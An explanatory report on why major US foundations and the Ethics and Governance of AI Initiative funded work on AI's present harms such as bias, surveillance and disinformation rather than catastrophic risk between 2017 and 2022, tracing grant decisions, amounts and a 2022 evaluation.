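# Why large US foundations funded work on AI's present harms rather than catastrophic risk, 2017–2022

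## Two kinds of AI risk and who paid to study them before 2017

Between 2017 and 2022, several of the largest private foundations in the United States began funding work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that direct how people build and use AI. The Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, made grants through their own programs. A pooled fund, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, opened in January 2017. Nearly all of this money went to work on fairness, accountability, the quality of public information and civil rights. Almost none went to work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, although other donors were already funding research on them. It is unclear whether the large foundations considered these risks and decided against funding such work, or never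 considered them.

### Near-term harms and catastrophic risk

Near-term harms are the damage from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. McGlinchey, director of the Ford Foundation's technology program, describes a typical case in *Lessons from the Table*, a history of a Ford project. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against Facebook and ten of its advertisers. The ACLU argued that Facebook's targeting tools violated civil-rights law by keeping women and older men from seeing job advertisements. Six months later Facebook announced that it would stop letting advertisers restrict job advertisements by gender, race or age. The complaint involved identifiable groups of people, an existing law and a company able to change its product.

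Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, loss of human control or a comparable disaster. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent collapse. In an October 2016 report, White House advisers described one such scenario, in which AI systems design better and better AI systems until people can neither understand nor control them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control, quotes the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The advisers wrote that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy". In an interview that autumn, President Obama similarly said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security, though he allowed for some precaution.

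Several problems, including autonomous weapons, computer security and human oversight, belong to both kinds of risk. A single weapon that selects its own targets can kill the wrong person, and a large arsenal of them could turn a border incident into a war that nobody ordered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, put $136,000 of its 2015 AI grants into a study of how to keep such weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. A security flaw that exposes medical records today might let an attacker shut down a power grid later. On human oversight, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that the 2015 grants also paid for a project at Carnegie Mellon University on making AI systems explain their decisions to people. Civil-rights groups were then asking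 for something similar from the software that banks and employers used. A foundation that already cared about weapons, security or accountable decisions could have moved into catastrophic risk without adopting a new mission, so the near absence of such grants is harder to explain than the two labels suggest.

### How a large foundation decides

Large foundations decide most of what they will fund before anyone reads a proposal. The Hewlett Foundation (2021), in guiding principles for its board, makes members responsible for the founders' values, the choice of president and the overall budget, and describes their approach as "responsive rather than proactive". The president sets the agenda and the staff recommend strategies. Board members may raise "issues the president or staff may not have fully considered", but Hewlett expects new directions to come mainly from the president and staff.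 According to Devex's *At the MacArthur Foundation, new chief pushes for large-scale financing*, MacArthur's board sets policies and strategies with the foundation's committees and must approve any grant above $500,000.

A program strategy, the foundation's published statement of what a grantmaking program is for and whom it will fund, narrows the mission further. In its technology strategy, the Ford Foundation begins its description of the problem with "Technology is never neutral," then cites discriminatory advertising for housing and jobs, and biased algorithms that have led to more police in communities of color. It mentions AI by name once, alongside facial recognition, as something to govern in defense of fundamental rights. Such a strategy contains a framing, a funder's account of what the problem with AI is, which determines who looks like a natural grantee. Under Ford's framing,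 a civil-rights litigator plainly qualifies, while a computer scientist who wants to study how to control future systems would have to argue that the work fits.

Program officers then seek out grantees. The Ford Foundation (2014) explained that its officers, who have "deep ties to the communities with which they work", look for promising people and help them write their proposals. Ford was making about 1,400 grants a year at the time, and fewer than one in a hundred unsolicited applications succeeded. In *An Opportunity for Transparency*, Palmer (2023) writes that MacArthur's staff also invite most applications for project grants and that very few letters of inquiry succeed.

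American foundations as a whole seem a little more open to outsiders. *Serving the Public Good (by Invitation Only)* (Smith, 2015) found that 28 percent of some 96,000 foundations would accept an unsolicited proposal, as would 58 percent of those with assets of $100 million or more. *How often do foundations accept unsolicited requests for funds?* (Sato, 2025) used tax filings for 2023 and found a share of only 38 percent among private foundations of that size, though 55 percent of the foundations in a separate survey said they were willing. Accepting applications may mean little in practice. Ford accepted them through its website and funded almost none.

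An early framing therefore tends to last. Officers know the field they came from, they can cite the strategy when they turn down work outside it, and past grantees apply again. *Why retaining funders beats finding new ones* (Meyers Emery, 2026) reports that nonprofits receive on average 60 percent of their private foundation money from funders who have supported them before, and that the share was 70 percent in 2023. Those averages cover nonprofits of every kind and come from after the period, but one organization's records show the same pattern in this field. The *Funder List* of Data & Society, a New York research institute on the social effects of data and automation, includes Ford in every year from 2014 to 2023 except 2020, when an earlier grant was still running.

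Foundations do change how they frame their work when a strategy ends. MacArthur scheduled its programs on nuclear weapons, Nigeria, criminal justice and climate to end between 2023 and 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *Why We're Looking to Support New Work* leaves the final choice of their successors to the board. At other times, a new subject needs a staff member to propose it. If no one does, the board has nothing to refuse, so a foundation's silence about catastrophic risk is weak evidence that anyone there rejected it.

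### The funding field up to 2016

In 2024, Freedman Consulting, a firm that advises American foundations, mapped AI funders for a client it did not name. On its map, social-impact funders want to use AI against social problems. Ethics-and-regulation funders worry about how technology can harm marginalized communities, and fund advocacy and regulation. Existential-risk funders worry about global catastrophe from advanced AI, and fund research, training for technical and policy specialists, and AI safety companies. Freedman had earlier consulted for one of Ford's civil-rights projects, and none of the four organizations it interviewed for this stage of its study was an existential-risk funder, so the map reflects the view from one side of the field. The groups were also less distinct a decade earlier, but the map is still a usable guide to funders' positions.

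Ford came to the ethics-and-regulation group through internet issues. In 2010, McGlinchey writes, the foundation grew concerned that companies and public agencies were using unaccountable automated processes to make decisions about jobs, credit, housing and criminal justice. The next year it set up a standing forum, the Table, for four civil-rights organizations and six groups working on media justice or public interest technology, which applies technical expertise to the work of government, civil society and rights groups. The Table grew to more than thirty members. In February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of personal records, the Table produced its Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) lists fourteen organizations behind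 the principles, including the NAACP and the ACLU. The organizations called for an end to high-tech profiling, closer scrutiny of computerized decisions, respect for constitutional privacy and free association, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. The announcement does not mention AI, but it includes much of what the foundations later funded as AI policy.

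In February 2015 Ford, MacArthur, the Knight Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Mozilla Foundation launched the NetGain Partnership. Together the five were already spending about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues, according to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*. Their six commitments covered affordable access, the online public sphere, education, leadership, privacy and security, and good data practice within philanthropy. None was about AI. According to the NetGain Partnership, each foundation wanted to learn how digital technology "would undermine or advance the issues they were developed to address". People who start from that question will find new threats to their existing causes, but are less likely to find a danger unrelated to any of them.

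The NetGain partners coordinated their grantmaking more than they pooled their money. A year after the launch, they announced $18 million for public interest technology, but only $1.25 million of this was new joint money, as Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech* (2016) reported. The foundations had granted the other $17 million or so individually.

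Technology companies were involved in several of the new research groups from the start. danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, founded Data & Society in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, which made its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Foundations soon followed. MacArthur gave $1.2 million in two grants, and Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* lists Gates, Omidyar and Ford among the other backers. In July 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, a symposium that New York University held with the White House and later grew into a research institute. The symposium's full title ended with "in the Near-Term", and NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* gives its time horizon as five to ten years.

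That September Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that groups from both communities later joined. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) presented it as a new model of "open collaboration and accountability". Data & Society (2017) joined the following May, complaining that "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" surrounded AI and calling for grounded research. Human Rights Watch and UNICEF joined too, as did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main academic centers for catastrophic risk, which chose to work on safety-critical AI.

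Few funders supported work on existential risk. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, most of it for technical work, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the Institute's program. Open Philanthropy was at first run by GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (GiveWell, 2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving last year (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Unlike most of the large foundations, the Institute used an open call, and it chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Personal ties mattered here as well. Open Philanthropy disclosed friendships, past jobs and a shared house linking its staff to applicants.

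Groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI spent little before 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The figures for company research are rough guesses based on $300,000 per researcher, and the totals exclude near-term AI policy. They are not comparable with NetGain's $50 million a year, because that money covered all kinds of internet issues and the partners did not say how much of it concerned automated decisions.

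The estimate appeared in February 2017, a month after the Initiative's launch. It raised the concern that grants for AI safety would run out in 2018 and mentioned, as one possible source of relief, the $27 million just announced at the MIT Media Lab, "whose exact plans remain unspecified". Someone tracking safety funding therefore could not yet tell which kind of risk the new fund would address. The *AI Fund FAQ* from Knight Foundation, one of the fund's backers, compares it with the work of the White House, Data & Society, the Partnership on AI, AI Now and AI100, a long-running Stanford study. The list omits the Future of Life Institute, but the question was about initiatives of the past year, and the Institute's program was older.

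The most direct explanation for where the foundations' money went is their mission. They were built to advance equality and civil rights, and they treated AI as a new setting for that work. Another explanation is evidence. Near-term harms had documented cases, such as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a risk score used in criminal courts, while Open Philanthropy was reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. The third explanation is that funders were influenced by the people they already knew and by what technology companies preferred to have studied. These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different expectations. If evidence was decisive, stronger signs of danger should have moved the money. If mission was decisive, grants should have stayed with rights groups however capable AI became. If networks were decisive, the money should have shifted when the people changed.

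## The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative is a good first test of these explanations because its evaluators published a list of its grants with the amounts. It opened on January 10, 2017, as the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with $27 million. Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman committed $10 million each, according to Omidyar Network's launch announcement (2017). The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, the arts and American cities, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group, committed $1 million each. Ford and MacArthur were not among the donors, and Hewlett gave less than 4 percent of the total, so the fund's choices are poor evidence of what those three foundations thought about AI.

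The total is a little uncertain. In a 2022 evaluation for the research firm Caribou Digital, Etulain, Barry and Horváth counted $26 million and left out Pallotta. (They credit Omidyar Network's $10 million to Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded.) Pallotta was still on the fund's list of donors in July 2017 but was not among the funders the Initiative thanked in 2019. The evaluators do not explain the difference.

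The three largest donors formed a governing board with two anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which were to do much of the work. Knight Foundation named eight principals: its president, Alberto Ibargüen; Hoffman; Pierre Omidyar; Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab; Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of Berkman Klein; and Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. Half of them worked for the institutions that would receive most of the money. Knight argued that a university base would bring in voices that an industry-led effort might miss, and it promised to widen the group. The Miami Foundation, which had managed money for Knight before, handled the administration.

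### The questions at the launch

In the announcement, Omidyar Network listed five questions that the fund might take up:

- How can specialists explain a field as complex as AI to other people?
- How can designers make ethics and moral values central to new technology?
- What controls would minimize AI's potential harm to society and maximize its benefits?
- How can engineers and entrepreneurs stay free to innovate and profit while society stays informed and their work reflects the public interest?
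- How can a wider range of people help build the tools and analyze their social effects?

None of the five deals with weapons, mass death or loss of control over advanced systems. The founders' examples came from daily life: news feeds, loans and jobs. Ito wanted to keep machines from amplifying human biases, and Hoffman pointed to hidden decisions in education, transportation, health care, criminal justice and the economy.

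The question about controls is still broad enough to cover catastrophic risk. Zittrain also came close to the subject when he described a "shift of reasoning and judgment away from people", a phrase that someone worried about losing control of advanced AI might use, but he went on to talk about accountability, autonomy and dignity. The launch announcement was publicity and had to suit several donors, so its omissions prove little.

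The anchor institutions gave a fuller diagnosis in a joint proposal that April, which Etulain and colleagues quote. They saw one gap between the people who knew how to build AI and the people who understood its legal and social effects, and another between a small group of experts and a large public that knew little about the systems affecting it. Both gaps exist for catastrophic risk too. But if the problem is that these groups do not understand each other, the natural grantees are conveners, teachers and interdisciplinary centers, such as the Media Lab and Berkman Klein.

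### Three areas and nine grantees

The fund narrowed its focus in July 2017, when it committed its first $7.6 million. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, the core areas were media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Ibargüen called the round "just a beginning". In *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the Berkman Klein Center promised further work on problems common to all three areas, such as the global governance of AI and the way AI can reinforce existing biases.

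Work on catastrophic risk could probably have entered the initiative most easily through global governance. Autonomous vehicles might have been another route, since their failures can kill people, but the Media Lab treated them largely as a moral problem. Its Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare if it could save either its passengers or certain pedestrians. The site had already collected 2.5 million answers, according to Knight Foundation.

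The fund's managers later renamed it the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and reworded the areas as justice, information quality, and "autonomy and interaction", which included self-driving cars and the public's moral intuitions about machines. On its website, the Initiative called these "among the most impactful, near-term arenas" in which people were deploying automation and machine learning. This is an unusually plain statement of a time horizon. It may mean that whoever chose the areas compared near-term subjects with longer-term ones and preferred the near-term, or only that they looked at where governments and companies were already installing machine learning and picked the three places that seemed to matter most. The sentence on the website begins "At present", which left room to change the list.

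The anchor institutions took $5.9 million of the first round, and seven other organizations shared $1.7 million:

- Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong group that Berkman Klein had incubated, held workshops on how culture, economics and politics were shaping AI in Asia.
- ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, studied AI in Latin America. With Berkman Klein it also hosted a symposium on inclusion that drew more than 170 people from over 40 countries.
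- AI Now examined bias, data collection and health care as AI entered critical infrastructure.
- Data & Society used ethnography to study the human labor hidden inside supposedly automatic systems.
- Access Now, a digital-rights group, helped authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law due to take effect in 2018.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, England, worked on making AI systems easier to interpret, which the GDPR had made urgent.
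- FAT ML held a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

The conference outlasted the other projects. It had been a small annual workshop attached to larger meetings, and the grant helped it become an independent conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. One of its organizers told the evaluators that the conference had made the subject respectable in technical fields that "had previously not taken these topics very seriously". The Initiative therefore helped build an academic field about fairness as well as paying for projects.

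### Who chose the grants

According to Etulain and colleagues, a steering committee began advising on procedures and grantees in October 2017. It had 18 members, six of whom could vote. The evaluators do not name the members. The fund had announced its first grants three months earlier, so the committee as a body cannot have chosen the three core areas.

The committee hired Tim Hwang as director to coordinate the choice of projects with the anchor institutions and oversee all the grants. Hwang had led Google's public policy work on AI from 2014 to 2016, which is relevant to the later charge that the fund served industry. CSET's *Tim Hwang*, a biography from the Georgetown research center he later joined, lists outreach to governments and civil society on AI's social effects as part of the Google job. He therefore already knew many of the people who would apply for grants.

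The evaluators say the selection process reflected a "Silicon Valley mindset", with the Initiative making decisions quickly, as opportunities came up, and without much formal procedure. Martin Tisné of Luminate remembered AI ethics in 2016 as a field that "hadn't taken shape at all". Informality makes some sense in such a field, but it also leaves few records of what the decision-makers turned down.

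Hwang explained his test for a grant in a 2017 VentureBeat interview, *Governments probably don't need a minister of AI*. He said the big question for the fund was "What's going to get systematically underinvested in to public detriment?" His examples included tools for auditing the scores that courts use to predict reoffending, and federated learning, a way to train a model while leaving most personal data on people's own devices. He thought neither would get enough money, even during an AI investment boom.

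Catastrophic risk would have easily passed this test for anyone who took the danger seriously. In 2016, groups trying to reduce existential risk from AI had spent only about a quarter of what the fund had just raised. Hwang did not mention the subject in the interview. In October 2019, after leaving the Initiative, he gave a public talk. According to the organizers' summary, Texas Grand Challenges' *AI Is Tricky* (2019), he said it was not realistic to imagine machines taking control and destroying humanity as they do in the "Terminator" films. The remark is consistent with him thinking catastrophic risk far-fetched, but it is weak evidence that he had rejected it as a subject for funding, because it is a paraphrased comment about films, made after he had stopped choosing grants.

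### Where the money went

The Initiative awarded $23,325,884 through three channels. The amounts below come from Etulain and colleagues, and the shares and averages follow from them.

| Channel | Awards | Amount | Share of money | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62.1% | $2.9 million |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% | $279,000 |
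| Challenge grants | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% | $107,000 |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

The evaluators also mention 39 grantees and 42 projects, but do not reconcile those counts with the 41 awards. They do not account for the other $2.7 million or so that the donors gave, though some of it presumably paid for staff and administration.

Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 over three years and the Media Lab $6,167,663 over two. They spent it on a wide range of work. Berkman Klein trained state attorneys general and their staff, advised the expert group behind the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and supported an art program that staged more than 45 exhibitions. The Media Lab built Gobo, a tool that lets people adjust the algorithms behind their social media feeds, and ran a study that found no difference in how women and men describe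 heart pain. Together, the two institutions urged Massachusetts legislators to look harder at software that scores defendants before trial, and the legislators changed their bill accordingly.

The table understates Harvard's share because five other Harvard programs received about $1.3 million in total. Including them, Harvard received 41 percent of all the money, and Harvard and MIT together received 68 percent. The Initiative shared the values of the civil-rights groups that Ford had been supporting, but academic institutions, which made up 18 of the 39 grantees, received 80 percent of the money, while four advocacy organizations received 5 percent.

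Network grants went to organizations that Hwang or the anchor institutions already knew. The Markup, a new investigative newsroom covering technology, received the largest grant, $750,000. Harvard's Shorenstein Center received $700,000 for research on media manipulation. AI Now received $662,000, and the ACLU of Massachusetts received $500,000 for a campaign against government use of face surveillance. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human-rights cases, received $300,000 to study pretrial risk scores and related questions.

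Some network grants were highly technical. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave $400,000 to teams under Moritz Hardt at Berkeley and Zachary Lipton at Carnegie Mellon to make work on fairness and explainability in machine learning more scientifically rigorous. In its announcement, the Initiative spoke of moving AI from "alchemy" toward engineering principles. Safety researchers have the same ambition, so the Initiative had no objection in principle to basic technical work, but it applied that work to lending, hiring, policing and news.

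Hwang himself later received a grant. The evaluators list him and the University of Texas at Austin as grantees for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation, at "$400,000 each". If both had received that much, the network grants would add up to well over the total in the table, so the two probably shared $400,000.

Only the challenge grants were open to all applicants. Knight said at the launch that the fund was not planning an open call, but the Initiative opened one on AI and the news in September 2018. More than 500 applicants entered, about half from outside the United States, and seven won. The Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* describes their projects. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organization, investigated automated decisions in Latin America, and the City University of New York's journalism school trained community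 reporters to examine AI systems. The *Seattle Times* covered automation and work for a year. MuckRock and Legal Robot built software for sorting through government documents and contracts, Tattle built tools for fact-checkers dealing with WhatsApp rumors in India, and the Rochester Institute of Technology worked on detecting faked video and audio.

About 97 percent of the Initiative's money went to the anchor institutions and their contacts, and the rest was only for projects about news. A researcher with a proposal on catastrophic risk therefore never had an open competition to enter. The shortage of grants for work on catastrophic risk could mean that the Initiative's leaders turned proposals down, but it could as easily mean that they received none.

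### The 2022 evaluation

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to find out what the Initiative had achieved. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, including proposals, grant agreements and final reports. They sought 37 interviews and completed 30: 25 with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and two with outsiders who knew the Initiative. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight replied. The Initiative had never stated how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators reconstructed a theory of change afterward and measured the results against it.

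They found that the grantees had produced more than 250 publications and over a dozen software products. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations, and nearly as many had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies. Ten grantees, about one in four, linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven reported no effect beyond the work they produced.

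The evidence for those policy changes varies in strength. The best-supported case involves the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000. Its researchers published a paper on the gap between automated fairness tests and European discrimination law, and Amazon used their ideas for a bias test in its cloud software. Amazon publicly credited the paper, so the claim does not depend on the institute's own account.

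The ACLU of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a policy counsel, campaigned for local bans on face surveillance, and credited the lawyer with helping to win seven of them. The bans are a matter of public record, but it is harder to know how many cities would have passed them without the lawyer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with a $235,000 grant, took part in a multi-year campaign for a New York City law that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool they use. The Initiative can claim at most part of the credit for that law.

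Reports like these can show that grantees did the work and reached particular officials before a decision, but not what would have happened without the grant. Grantees also have an interest in pleasing a funder, and those with a success to describe have more reason to answer a survey, so the reports may overstate the grants' influence. They also leave out some influence on technology companies, because confidentiality agreements kept some grantees from discussing it.

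The evaluators were more critical of the Initiative's choice of grantees, which they thought it could have done more to diversify. They noted that 80 percent of the funds went to academic institutions, and they counted only six grantees, or 15 percent, outside the United States, with two each in South America, the United Kingdom and Asia. That count omits the University of Regina in Canada, which received $275,000 for research on misinformation, so the true share was probably a little higher.

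The evaluators judged the Initiative against its own goals, which had never included preventing catastrophe, and did not ask whether it had chosen the right dangers. One of their recommendations was that future funders scan the field and survey its priorities before selecting projects. This suggests that the Initiative had not done so systematically, although the evaluators do not say so. If it had not, catastrophic risk may never have been compared with the subjects that the Initiative funded.

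### Exceptions to the near-term framing

Three grants, totaling $782,976 or 3.4 percent of the money, funded work with some connection to catastrophic risk. That figure overstates spending on the subject, because much of the work was about something else.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has close ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, received $252,291 for work on interpretability, or understanding why a machine-learning system makes the decisions it does. Safety researchers want interpretability so they can catch a dangerous system before it acts, but the Initiative wanted it because of the GDPR. The Leverhulme researchers held workshops with lawyers and published on methods for finding representations inside AI models that people can interpret. When the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave Harvard computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez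 $135,000 for similar research, it argued that a useful explanation "depends on who is asking". That advice is sensible for a court or a hospital but less helpful for a system that nobody has built yet.

Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict received $280,685 to study what its researchers call war algorithms. They wrote more than a dozen articles on how the laws of war apply to AI and briefed governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee called for new rules on autonomous weapons in 2021, and the evaluators tentatively link this to the program's research. Of the three grants, this one dealt most directly with killing. But the research focused on how armies could use AI within existing international law, and the possibility of AI starting or widening a war was at most a secondary concern.

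The third recipient was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Etulain and colleagues list it as a grantee at $250,000. Dafoe, its director, confirms in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the fund made a grant of that size, and says GovAI had collaborated on it with Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then finishing a doctorate at Yale. GovAI was plainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Its publications that year included a paper on policy for superintelligent AI and an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could devastate civilization. Most of its support came from other funders. Dafoe writes in the same report that Open Philanthropy had recently awarded £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute.

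The fund's grant and money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supported a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about subjects such as automation at work and trust in technology companies, and about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Twenty-two percent expected its effects to be bad on balance, another 12 percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that included possible human extinction, and 5 percent chose "extremely good".

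A funder interested in near-term problems could also find some encouragement in the survey. Of 13 AI governance problems, respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy as the most important and the most likely to affect people within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe also found that a message about AI's threat to humanity did not change people's views on military investment or cooperation with China.

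The evaluators write that the Initiative funded a public opinion survey that had not yet appeared, but their bibliography includes the American survey from January 2019. They may have meant one of the later surveys that Zhang and Dafoe planned to run in Europe, China and other countries with the same grant. The bibliography also includes a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The respondents put a lot of trust in international and scientific organizations to shape AI.

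GovAI's grant was one of the 29 network grants, so it came through Hwang or the anchor institutions. Zhang and Dafoe also thank Hwang, among others, for comments on the survey. By January 2019 at the latest, then, the Initiative's director knew one of the main research groups on catastrophic risk and had commented on a study that asked about extinction. This does not show whether anyone at the Initiative considered making catastrophic risk a program area. A $250,000 grant for a survey needed a personal contact and a good proposal, but not a decision about the Initiative's priorities.

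## What MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar and Hewlett funded on their own

Each foundation's own grants show what it wanted from AI policy better than the Initiative does. MacArthur mostly gave a few AI policy groups general support, which they could spend as they liked. Ford treated AI as part of a larger program on technology and civil rights. Omidyar Network tried to get engineers and companies to think harder about the harm their products might do. Hewlett funded the work most closely related to catastrophic risk through its large cybersecurity program.

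### MacArthur's general support

MacArthur was interested in AI before the Initiative existed. *Data & Society Research Institute*, the foundation's list of its awards to that group, includes $400,000 in 2014 to study "intelligent systems", meaning software that takes over judgment and control from human managers. MacArthur wanted experts to find principles that would hold across medicine, finance, transportation and security, and turn them into legal recommendations. People who worry about catastrophic risk also worry about handing control to software, but MacArthur was thinking of those fields as they then were.

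On January 27, 2017, seventeen days after the Initiative opened, MacArthur announced that it had helped to form the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had announced the previous September. Sears (2017), in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that he would represent philanthropy on its first board, which would have equal numbers of seats for companies and outsiders. He thought several problems would need philanthropic help, including bias against disadvantaged groups, AI systems that people could not understand or hold to account, and threats to civil rights, civil liberties, and "security and safety". He did not explain what he meant by safety, which could refer to a faulty self-driving car or to losing control of an advanced system. Some of MacArthur's grants are ambiguous in the same way.

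The MacArthur Foundation gave the Partnership on AI $1 million in 2017, $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022, all for general operations. The foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* also lists $5,000 for an event on ethics at a 2019 machine-learning conference. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had joined the Partnership to work on safety-critical AI, which was one of the Partnership's six themes in 2020 and one of its five programs in 2022. If the Partnership had divided the 2020 and 2022 grants evenly among its themes and programs, about $283,000 would have gone to safety-critical AI. It probably did not divide them evenly, and safety-critical AI can include ordinary accidents, so the amount for catastrophic risk could be much smaller.

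MacArthur gave AI Now $1.5 million in 2017 for a little over four years of general support, more than twice what the Initiative gave it. According to MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, AI Now was to study bias and inclusion, labor, basic rights and liberties, and "critical infrastructure and safety". Safety is again on the list, this time alongside infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, but it is not among the themes of the AI Now symposium that MacArthur supported that July with another $10,000. The symposium took place at the MIT Media Lab, one of the Initiative's anchor institutions, so the two groups of funders were already supporting some of the same people.

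Smaller awards show more clearly what MacArthur's staff wanted from particular projects. In 2018 and 2019 the foundation spent $55,000 on workshops where lawyers discussed court challenges to automated decisions in employment, public benefits and criminal justice. AI Now organized the workshops, the first with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New York University's Center on Race, Inequality and the Law. In 2021 MacArthur gave that center $250,000, partly to plan a network of scholars, advocates and lawyers concerned with AI in the criminal legal system.

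MacArthur gave Data & Society $600,000 in 2018 and $900,000 in 2020 for general support. It added $41,000 for a study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York and $12,000 for a workshop on AI for artists, academics and technologists of color. It also paid for two meetings at which the institute considered its own possible futures.

From 2020 MacArthur ran these grants through a program called Technology in the Public Interest. The foundation's June 2022 description of the program, also titled *Technology in the Public Interest*, says that MacArthur made grants by invitation only and preferred general support. It looked for organizations that contributed to at least two of its five approaches: broadening the range of groups in the field, connecting them, supporting research, building movements and strengthening the law. An interdisciplinary institute such as Data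 & Society could easily do two of these. A small technical group studying how to control advanced AI might have contributed only to research, and it would first have needed an invitation.

MacArthur gave the Partnership, AI Now and Data & Society a total of about $5.7 million between 2017 and 2022, 97 percent of it in general support. Grantees value general support because they can respond to events without asking permission. Because of this freedom, MacArthur's records show which organizations its staff trusted, but often not which risks those organizations studied with the money.

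### Ford's technology program

Ford's technology program was larger and less focused on AI. In January 2021 it had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees, according to the foundation's *Technology & Society*. Ford also listed $7 million for international work, but did not say whether this was part of the $14 million. It listed a $50 million catalyst fund for public interest technology for 2020 to 2022 as well, which averaged nearly $17 million a year, more than the program's regular budget. Another 27 grantees shared $38 million through BUILD, which makes longer, more flexible grants to strengthen organizations.

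All of these figures cover more than AI. The program also dealt with broadband access, privacy, disinformation, competition among technology companies, and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Biased algorithms and surveillance were closest to AI, and Ford did not say how much it spent on them. Comparing the $14 million with what other donors spent on AI safety would therefore exaggerate Ford's interest in AI, perhaps by a lot.

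Ford chose the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, the forum it set up in 2011, as its example of success. It credited the forum with Google's ban on ads for predatory payday loans and with city and state bans on facial recognition. Ford had an interest in making this claim, and some of the facial recognition bans may be ones that the ACLU of Massachusetts credited partly to its grant from the Initiative.

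Ford's grants to AI organizations were small and specific. In August 2019 it approved $250,000 for AI Now to study AI's effects on rights and liberties (Ford Foundation, *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*). The same month it gave the Partnership on AI $25,000 for a meeting where low-wage workers could comment on its recommendations (Ford Foundation, *For the AI and Worker Voices Convening*). A grant of $200,000 followed in December 2020 for pilot projects in the Partnership's work on "shared prosperity", which Ford titled *To ensure workers have a voice in influencing artificial intelligence progress*.

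MacArthur and Ford both funded the Partnership, but MacArthur's money could have paid for work on safety-critical AI, while Ford's was for workers. Ford classed both of its grants under "Fair economies" rather than technology, so a count of AI grants that included only those marked as technology would miss them.

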